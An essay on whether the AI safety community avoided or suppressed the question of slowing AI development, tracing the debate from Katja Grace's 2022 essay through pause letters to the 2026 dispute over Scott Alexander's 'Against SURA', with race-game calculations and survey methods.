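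Later events in Britain support Alfour more than his critics. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 members of both houses, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister in September to support a bill to ban superintelligence. That is a much bolder request than the statement the 112 had signed. Lake has also done much more than sign. Mansfield (2026) reported in October, in *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*, that he would call for binding rules and an international agreement, and Davies (2026) followed in November with *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*. The government opposes the bill, though. AI also advanced a great deal during those months, so ControlAI can't claim all the credit. Perrigo (2026) describes bills in the United States as well as Britain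 in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

Buteau now leads ControlAI's work in Canada. Writing under the name Ishual, he described his earlier call for researchers at AI companies to speak out as an attempt to start a preference cascade, the kind of rapid collapse that Ana set off. In *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!* (Ishual, 2026), he reports that he has personally briefed more than 135 Canadian lawmakers since July 2025 and that more than 40 now publicly support ControlAI's statement. That is about 30% of those he briefed, compared with about 75% in Britain, which suggests that persuasion is easier in some countries than in others.

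### The case for restraint

Someone can be completely frank with a lawmaker and still think it unwise to organise a popular movement. Leicht argues in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025) that such a movement would probably harm the cause it was meant to help.

His first reason is that nobody yet knows which policies will work, so advocates have to keep changing what they ask for. If a movement had formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or a fixed limit on the computing power used in training, its demands would already be obsolete. Movements find it hard to change their demands because members see a change as a betrayal. Road safety campaigners could move from seatbelts to speed limits because everyone could count the deaths, but there is no such count for the risk of extinction.

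Leicht also expects other causes to take over a movement. To attract many people, it would have to appeal to those who worry about jobs, the environment or the power of technology companies, and these worries are easier to campaign on than loss of control. Politicians could then satisfy the movement with laws that do little to reduce the danger its founders cared about.

Leicht's third concern is that an organised campaign would make sincere public support look fake. In 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws, and he thinks this happened partly because senators believed the opposition to the ban was spontaneous. If AI safety donors had paid to organise it, the other side could have dismissed it. Finally, he fears that people would blame researchers and policy experts for the protesters' worst behaviour. Radical groups can make moderates look reasonable,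 but only if the public can tell them apart, which is difficult when both have the same donors. He prefers organisations that speak for a particular group, such as young people or artists.

Guilt by association is a real danger. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reports that the Trump administration has attacked effective altruism for promoting AI "doom". Restraint might not have prevented this, since Leicht himself noted that officials were already watching where AI safety money went. His point about obsolete demands applies less to the British bill, which would prohibit superintelligence itself and so doesn't depend on current training methods. The bill would still need a workable definition of superintelligence, and regulators would need a way to tell when a company was close to it.

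Leicht gives his reasons openly, and they are about what would work, so his position is not self-censorship. But his advice could lead others to censor themselves. He wants funders to distance themselves very clearly from movement-building and credible organisations to stay out of it. If they all did this, an employee who came to think Leicht was wrong would find it risky to say so.

Polarisation can also make people less willing to speak. The post *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* divided the community over the race to superintelligence, and one commenter objected that people can argue against the race without sorting everyone into camps. Once there are camps, someone who wants a slowdown but not a ban may stay silent to avoid being counted with either. A reply to Bagiński and Buteau raised the related worry that if safety researchers were expected to denounce the race,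 some would feel pressure to say things more extreme than they believe. This would replace one kind of preference falsification with another, and outsiders would have no better idea of what researchers thought.

### Telling a suppressed question from a settled one

People who have settled a question can usually say how they settled it. A newcomer who never hears colleagues discuss lobbying could therefore check whether they have settled the question by asking for their argument, preferably in writing, and for the best reply to it.

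| What to look at | People have settled it | People assume others have | People fear raising it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to "why don't we do this?" | Specific reasons, including a reply to the main objection | The name of someone else, who may name another person | Full answers in private and vague ones in meetings |
| Anonymous and signed opinions | Much the same | Much the same, with many people unsure | Clearly different |
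| People who leave for unrelated jobs | They keep the same view | They still have no view | Some begin to speak |
| Reaction to important new evidence | Somebody reopens the question | Nobody notices that it matters | People discuss the evidence but not what to do about it |

None of these signs is reliable alone. People who left an organisation may have done so because they disagreed with it, so their views may not represent those of the people who stayed. A manager may refuse to reopen a settled question simply because staff have already discussed it in three meetings. And a question that people settled openly in 2021 can later become suppressed, if the reasons for the answer no longer apply but asking is still embarrassing.

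A list experiment can measure the difference between anonymous and signed opinions even when people don't trust a promise of anonymity. A researcher shows half the respondents four harmless statements and the other half the same four plus "our field should publicly call for limits on AI". Everyone reports only how many statements they agree with, so nobody reveals their answer to the sensitive one. If the averages are 2.1 and 2.7, about 60% agree with it. If only 20% agree with it under their own names, the 40-point gap is a rough measure of self-censorship.

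The method needs many respondents. If individual counts typically vary by about one, a sample of 125, the size of AE Studio's, would give a margin of error of about 35 percentage points. Reducing this to 10 points would take more than 1,500 respondents, more people than worked full time on AI safety in 2025. An ordinary anonymous survey is more practical. It should include questions about what respondents think, what share of their colleagues they believe agree, and whether they have ever kept quiet about the subject at work and why. AE Studio's survey covered the first two for many topics, but it had no question about why people had kept quiet.

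## The question of slowing AI down, 2022 to 2026

Whether to slow AI development is the best-known question that people in AI safety may have avoided for social reasons. Katja Grace (2022) reported in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that when the idea came up, people worried about extinction usually answered "of course not" and then seemed to avoid thinking about it. Grace mocked this with an imaginary conversation in which some people spend fifteen years trying to design a godlike AI of perfect goodness, then give up. When someone else suggests trying to stop the building of dangerous AI, they dismiss the idea as delusional because it would mean coordinating a lot of people.

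Her strongest complaint was about this double standard, in which people tried harder when they met obstacles in technical research but dropped the idea of slowing AI when they met obstacles to it. Slowing down, as she used the term, included cutting funds for AI, moving researchers to safer work, and halting some kinds of work until people could be confident they were safe. She guessed that some such efforts were worth making but said she could go either way, and her main point was that people should think about the question.

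Grace also warned that she had seen only part of a large community, and that people elsewhere might have had different conversations. Some did discuss related ideas under other names, such as "differential progress", which means advancing safer technologies ahead of dangerous ones. robo (2024) gave a similar account to Grace's in *robo's Shortform*, a series of LessWrong comments, recalling that from 2013 to 2023 people worried about AI considered it gauche to ask governments to ban dangerous systems. Grace's essay was well known by 2024, so the two accounts may not be fully independent.

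### Why people said no

Some people had given their reasons in public, including Scott Alexander, who wrote an essay against slowing AI four months before Grace's. Its opening appears in the Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *Machine Alignment Monday 8/8/22* (2022). He imagined oil companies and environmentalists attending the same parties as members of one "fossil fuel community", where Greta Thunberg might get bored of protesting and become a coal baron. He said AI safety really did work like this.

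In Grace's summary, Alexander's reasons were that a slowdown would mostly hold back American and careful companies, that worldwide coordination is extremely hard, and that campaigning would betray friends at AI companies whose goodwill was useful for safety. Others told her that regulators wouldn't understand the technology, that the public would never be convinced, or that a delay would only mean dying a few years later. She also suspected motives that people were less ready to defend. Some may have hoped that advanced AI would arrive in time to extend their lives, some may have found the work fascinating, and some may have thought of sabotage or terrorism when they heard "slow down AI".

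Grace answered that people hold back valuable technologies all the time. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Nearly all countries have refrained from pursuing human cloning without explicitly coordinating. These examples refute the idea that people always build whatever is profitable. They are less reassuring about AI, because a country that holds back could be overpowered by one that doesn't, a risk that cloning doesn't pose.

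She rejected the charge of betrayal. Many AI researchers shared the fear of extinction, she argued, so urging caution was a way of cooperating with them. If safety researchers were afraid that AI companies would retaliate, she thought they should say so rather than call their silence loyalty. She also pointed out that ignorant regulators slow things down every day without meaning to.

She also doubted that the public was hard to convince. She had discussed AI risk with taxi drivers, her therapist and a make-up artist, and couldn't remember having any trouble. But one reader of the essay said that his friends and family thought he was crazy. Neither had a representative sample, though a pollster could have surveyed one for a few thousand dollars.

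### When is it worth racing?

The fear of losing a race was probably the most influential objection. Grace examined it with a simple game in which two players each own ten units of wealth and can spend one unit to build powerful AI. If only one builds, that player takes everything the other owns. But if anyone builds, there is some chance of a disaster in which both lose everything. The table gives a player's expected gain or loss.

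| Chance of disaster if anyone builds | Rival builds: build / wait | Rival waits: build / wait | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −1 / −10 | +9 / 0 | Build |
| 50% | −6 / −10 | −1 / 0 | Do what the rival does |
| 100% | −11 / −10 | −11 / 0 | Wait |

If p is the chance of disaster, building against a rival who waits yields 10(1 − p) − 10p − 1, or 9 − 20p, which is positive only when p is below 45%. Building against a rival who also builds yields −1 − 10p, which is better than the −10 from waiting only when p is below 90%. So the usual arms race exists only when p is below 45%. Between 45% and 90%, each player would prefer to wait if it trusted the other to wait too.

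These thresholds depend on Grace's assumption that losing to a rival is as bad as extinction. If the winner instead takes only two of the loser's ten units, building is better than waiting only if the chance of disaster is below about 8% when the rival waits, or below 50% when the rival builds. Someone who puts the chance at 20% should race in the original game, but in this version should wait if the rival does. So two people who agree about how dangerous AI is can still disagree about racing, if one thinks a Chinese victory would be nearly as bad as extinction and the other thinks it would be much better.

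Grace also built a spreadsheet in which players divide their effort between speed and safety. In one of her examples, unsafe AI has a 7% chance of causing doom, the rival puts everything into speed, and half of one's own safety work also makes the rival safer. The best policy is then to put everything into safety, because making the likely winner half safe is worth more than the lost chance of winning. Grace had a low opinion of these models and said only that they were better than the intuition that one must race.

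### The case against a slowdown at its strongest

Rohin Shah gave more technical objections in the discussion of the essay. One concerned overhangs, which build up when the means of making powerful AI keep improving while nobody uses them. Suppose better chips and algorithms double the amount of training the same money buys each year, and companies stop all large training runs for three years. The first company to resume can then train a system eight times larger than the last one, with no experience of the sizes in between. A hostile AI would also have more computing power available to help it take over.

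This is a drawback, but it doesn't cancel the delay. The company that resumes after three years gets roughly as far as it would have got without stopping, so nobody reaches the dangerous level any sooner. Researchers gain three years but lose the chance to study the intermediate systems. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much they could learn without those systems. Shah's argument is therefore stronger against an early pause, when researchers don't yet have models that resemble the dangerous ones, than against a pause just before models become dangerous.

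Shah also thought a slowdown would mainly affect careful companies. If the public demanded limits on building human-level AI, the rules might restrict companies that admitted to building it and miss those that claimed to be making ordinary software. He also preferred to use his own limited resources to make AI safe. That is a good reason for one researcher's choice, but it doesn't settle whether a field of several hundred people should have had someone working on a slowdown. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen thinks the field put far too little effort into public persuasion.

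Alexander praised Grace's essay but disputed one of her comparisons. She had argued that if AI would kill its makers, people could avoid building it as easily as they avoid eating sand. He replied that companies instead decide whether to build an AI that is 1% better than the best existing one, which usually brings prettier pictures or better predictions of protein structure and kills nobody. If each such step had a one in 1,000 chance of disaster, a company might reasonably take any one of them, but a hundred steps would carry a risk of about 9.5%. Good information alone might therefore not stop people, which is a reason for them to agree on a limit in advance.

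### From the pause letter to a call from inside the companies

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. No leading company stopped. Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the letter asked for too little, so he didn't sign it and called instead for an indefinite worldwide halt.

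Two months later, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement contained no call to slow down AI development, which presumably made it easier for the three company heads to sign.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute went further and called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. More than 100,000 people signed the statement. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to back an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

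On 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of helping to make models more capable there and at OpenAI. He wrote in a public letter that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Duncan (2026) is thoroughly hostile to the rationalist community in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, but tells readers who have only recently begun to worry about AI that Coxon's letter is probably why.

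Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, called for a slowdown the same month, with support from Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Musk. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposed laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that would serve the companies they regulate.

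The waiting period would slow AI development much more if AI begins to improve itself quickly than it would while progress is gradual. Suppose a company produces a much stronger model every 180 days and makes no progress towards the next one while it waits. A wait of 60 to 90 days would reduce its speed to between 67% and 75% of what it would have been. If AI cut the cycle to 30 days, the same wait would reduce the speed to between 25% and 33%.

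A newcomer who hears that nearly everyone now wants to slow AI down should therefore ask what each person means by that. The employees asked for tools that would make a slowdown possible, Amodei wants short compulsory waits, and the 2025 signatories want a prohibition. Someone could support any one of these and oppose the others.

### Did arguments or events change people's minds?

Grace had been arguing with people for months before she published her essay, and had the impression that they were moving towards her view. Someone who read a draft in mid-2022 was hesitant at first, but later recalled that strategies, including their own, changed a lot around the time the essay came out. These recollections suggest that arguments changed some minds before ChatGPT was released. But the essay came out only three weeks after ChatGPT, so either could explain what people did in 2023.

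The Pew Research Center found that 37% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in 2021, 38% in December 2022, and 52% in August 2023. By then, they had used ChatGPT or heard about it, and had seen famous scientists express alarm in the news. Arguments on LessWrong can't explain the rise, since few Americans can have read Grace.

ChatGPT and the polls were good evidence against the old objection that the public would never worry about AI. They had little bearing on the other two objections, which concerned whether a rival would overtake a company that stopped and how much harm an overhang would do. Someone responding only to the evidence would therefore have dropped just the first objection. A person who dropped all three in the spring of 2023 was probably responding partly to the change of mood around them.

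The draft's early reader also noticed that the arguments that spread most easily were often not Grace's. People objected to lost jobs, copyright violations and disinformation, and similar complaints could be made against many useful technologies. So some of the support for slowing AI down is for a different policy with the same name, and that support may not last if those complaints are addressed.

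### "Against SURA"

On 31 October 2026, Alexander published *Against SURA* on LessWrong. SURA, his label for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", covers the views that a company which takes alignment seriously must stop even if its competitors carry on, that its employees should quit even if they work on safety, and that a country should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if others continue. Alexander says the case against these views was conventional wisdom until about 2023, and that newcomers don't know anyone ever considered the alternative.

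*Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises Alexander's argument against SURA. Alexander's first choice, Plan A, is a global pause. He thinks it probably won't happen, so people should also prepare for Plan C, in which the race continues. Under Plan C, the careful companies build up a lead and pause together just before AI becomes very dangerous. They then work on making it safe, and release it just before the others catch up. Alexander argues that if careful companies and employees stop now, nobody will be able to do this. He also thinks SURA makes Plan A less likely.

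The disagreement is partly about probabilities that nobody knows. Suppose a global pause has a 20% chance of happening, and humanity has a 90% chance of surviving if it happens and a 50% chance if the race continues. The overall chance of survival is 58%. If SURA raises the chance of a pause to 30% but cuts the chance of surviving a race by a fifth, to 40%, the overall chance falls to 55%. But if the chance of surviving a race is only 10% to begin with, and SURA cuts it by a fifth, to 8%, the overall chance rises from 26% to about 33%. So someone who thinks alignment is nearly hopeless in a race should be much keener on SURA than someone who gives it even odds.

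Mowshowitz agrees that a global pause may well fail and that Plan C matters, and calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he expects reasonable versions of SURA to help a little even under Plan C, and he thinks public resignations obviously work. If he is right and survival in a race stays at 50% in the first example, SURA raises the overall chance of survival to 62%. Coxon's resignation supports his view on publicity. It is weaker evidence about safety researchers, because Coxon worked on making models more capable, whereas a company that loses a safety researcher may become more dangerous.

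In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Geoffrey Irving (2026) argues that Alexander attacked the weakest version of a unilateral pause. In Irving's version, a company announces that it has stopped its largest training runs, defines the pause in whatever way suits its own teams, and moves staff to alignment and products. If others don't follow, it resumes training. Alexander had defined SURA as having no plan for what to do if the race continues, so his argument doesn't apply to this proposal and doesn't show that all unilateral pauses are foolish.

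Irving also disputes the assumption that a company would more readily promise to pause if others do than pause unconditionally. To keep such a promise, its managers would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what competitors were doing and intended, which companies seldom do. In the middle range of Grace's game, where each player wants to do whatever the other does, a visible temporary pause might move both from building to waiting. If the attempt failed, the company would lose some of its lead. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, worries about this loss because he thinks companies need a lead to take precautions. He also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within three years, which would make a short pause now less urgent but also less dangerous to try. The AI company Mechanize sponsored his post, though he says this didn't affect his views.

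### Buterin's objection and Alexander's answer

Vitalik Buterin (2026), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects on moral grounds in *Contra Scott on SURA*. He has admired Alexander since he was a teenager, and uses Alexander's earlier essays against him. Those essays recommended "asymmetric weapons", such as logical debate, which work better for people who are right, unlike violence, which works equally well for people who are wrong. Buterin thinks Plan C resembles violence in this respect, because anyone who believes they are the good side can use it to justify racing. He sees little practical difference between it and the plans of American nationalists who want to get to powerful AI first.

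The objection is stronger because people are bad at judging themselves. If three companies each think they are the most careful, all three will race under Plan C, and at least two will be mistaken. But Buterin has only medium confidence in his view, and he accepts that the plan makes perfect sense to the people following it. Alexander worries that a rule that would be good if everyone followed it can harm the first person who follows it alone.

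Alexander replied that he too prefers a bargain. He wants a pause that includes governments or, failing that, one among the careful companies. But if bargaining fails, he doesn't think the better side should surrender. He supports the Democrats as the lesser of two evils and wouldn't ask their candidates to drop out and hand the election to the Republicans. He also wouldn't ask Ukrainians to desert their army because war is evil, or a country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs.

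*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes this reply and offers other comparisons. In one, drug cartels in Mexico are arming to overthrow the government, and a group of citizens arms to overthrow it first, promising to restore democracy afterwards. Pace asks whether the government, if it stops the cartels, should reward the citizens or arrest them too. In the last example, an AI safety company starts building a doomsday device because its staff are more upstanding than its competitor's.

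Each set of comparisons assumes something the other side disputes. Pace is right to object that a Ukrainian victory wouldn't threaten to destroy the world, whereas a careful company's AI might. But the Mexican government in his comparison can arrest both groups, while Alexander is asking what to do when nobody can stop the race. Which set fits better depends on how much safer the careful company's AI would be and how likely governments are to step in.

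### Does the new consensus discourage the opposite question?

Alexander says rationalists and effective altruists now have a consensus for SURA. Pace gives some support to the idea that people are penalized for disagreeing, since he writes that many people find Alexander's position deeply distasteful and morally wrong. Mowshowitz says that building something that might kill everyone seems "deontologically evil", meaning wrong under rules that hold whatever the consequences, though he adds that ethical people can disagree. Such language can make a junior researcher reluctant to ask whether staying at an AI company might be better.

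Within three days of Alexander's post, however, Mowshowitz and Irving had answered him at length and Decker had taken his side, which is not the silence that Grace described. Pace said that the strongest argument should win, and that he didn't want to win because of the number of replies. The companies are also racing, so someone who supports Plan C can find plenty of powerful people who agree. An Anthropic employee may feel pressure from friends to resign and from colleagues to stay.

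Alexander's case is also a poor test of what ordinary members can say, because he is famous and doesn't need a job in the field. An anonymous survey that asked about each part of SURA separately would be a better test. Most of the alignment researchers in AE Studio's survey favoured a pause or a dramatic slowdown, but many of them may also think safety staff should stay in their current jobs.

### Three newcomers who deferred

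A newcomer who deferred to the AI safety community in 2021 would have concluded that slowing AI down wasn't worth considering and that they should do technical research instead. Consulting other groups would hardly have helped, since few machine-learning researchers or politicians were proposing a slowdown either. The evidence at the time did suggest that a law was unlikely, because the public was only mildly concerned and the systems that would alarm people didn't exist yet. But a policy that is unlikely to succeed soon can still be worth thinking about. If lawmakers had a 5% chance of becoming interested within five years, a field of several hundred people could have assigned a few to work out what to ask for. According to robo, the public turned out to be somewhat receptive and the people worried about AI were unprepared.

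In 2023, the answer a newcomer heard depended on the month they asked. In January it would have been mostly the old view, along with some talk of Grace's essay. By June they would have found the experts divided, with many respected scientists calling for a pause and others, such as Shah, giving serious reasons against one. Someone who deferred carefully would have concluded that slowing AI was a reasonable aim and that its effects were very uncertain. That was a good answer on the evidence, and probably better than most people would have reached alone. An easy mistake would have been to add the signatures on the extinction statement to those on the pause letter, and so wrongly count Altman and Amodei as supporters of a pause.

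In late 2026 a newcomer hears that AI should slow down from AI company employees, their employers and many independent researchers. Forecasters also now expect powerful AI much sooner than they used to. Deferring on this broad point is reasonable because the support now comes from people with different interests, some of whom could lose money if AI slowed down. Company heads could also gain from rules that held back their rivals, so their support is weaker evidence than it looks. The same evidence doesn't support the further belief, which the newcomer may also pick up, that every safety researcher should resign. The people they would be deferring to disagree about that.

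So deference served the newcomer fairly well on what most informed people could see at the time, but badly in 2021 on a question that hardly anyone had examined, where people had mostly just agreed not to pursue it.

### Why the change doesn't prove the old view wrong

People can be right to change their minds without having been wrong before. If the chance of getting limits on AI was 5% in 2021 and is 40% now, it may have been right to advise against campaigning then and to advise it now. Even if limits are won, the 5% estimate could have been correct, since events with a 5% chance happen one time in twenty. Some people who support a slowdown today may not have changed their minds. Grace mentions the argument that if only a limited amount of slowing is possible, it is best saved until AI is close to being dangerous. Someone who believed that in 2022 could have opposed the pause letter and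 supported Amodei's call in 2026.

A community's opinion can also change when its membership does. Suppose a field had 100 members in 2021, of whom 10 favoured a slowdown. Another 200 people joined, 160 of them because they were already alarmed. The field would favour a slowdown by 170 to 130, although nobody had changed their mind. Newcomers who had never heard the old arguments would be in the majority, as Alexander says they are on SURA, and a vote would be weak evidence of whether those arguments were good.

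Any argument that the earlier consensus was mistaken has to rest on something its members could have known at the time, and the best candidate is public opinion. Many of them believed that ordinary people couldn't be persuaded to worry about AI. They could have checked this by talking to some, as Grace had been doing with her taxi drivers since before the pandemic.
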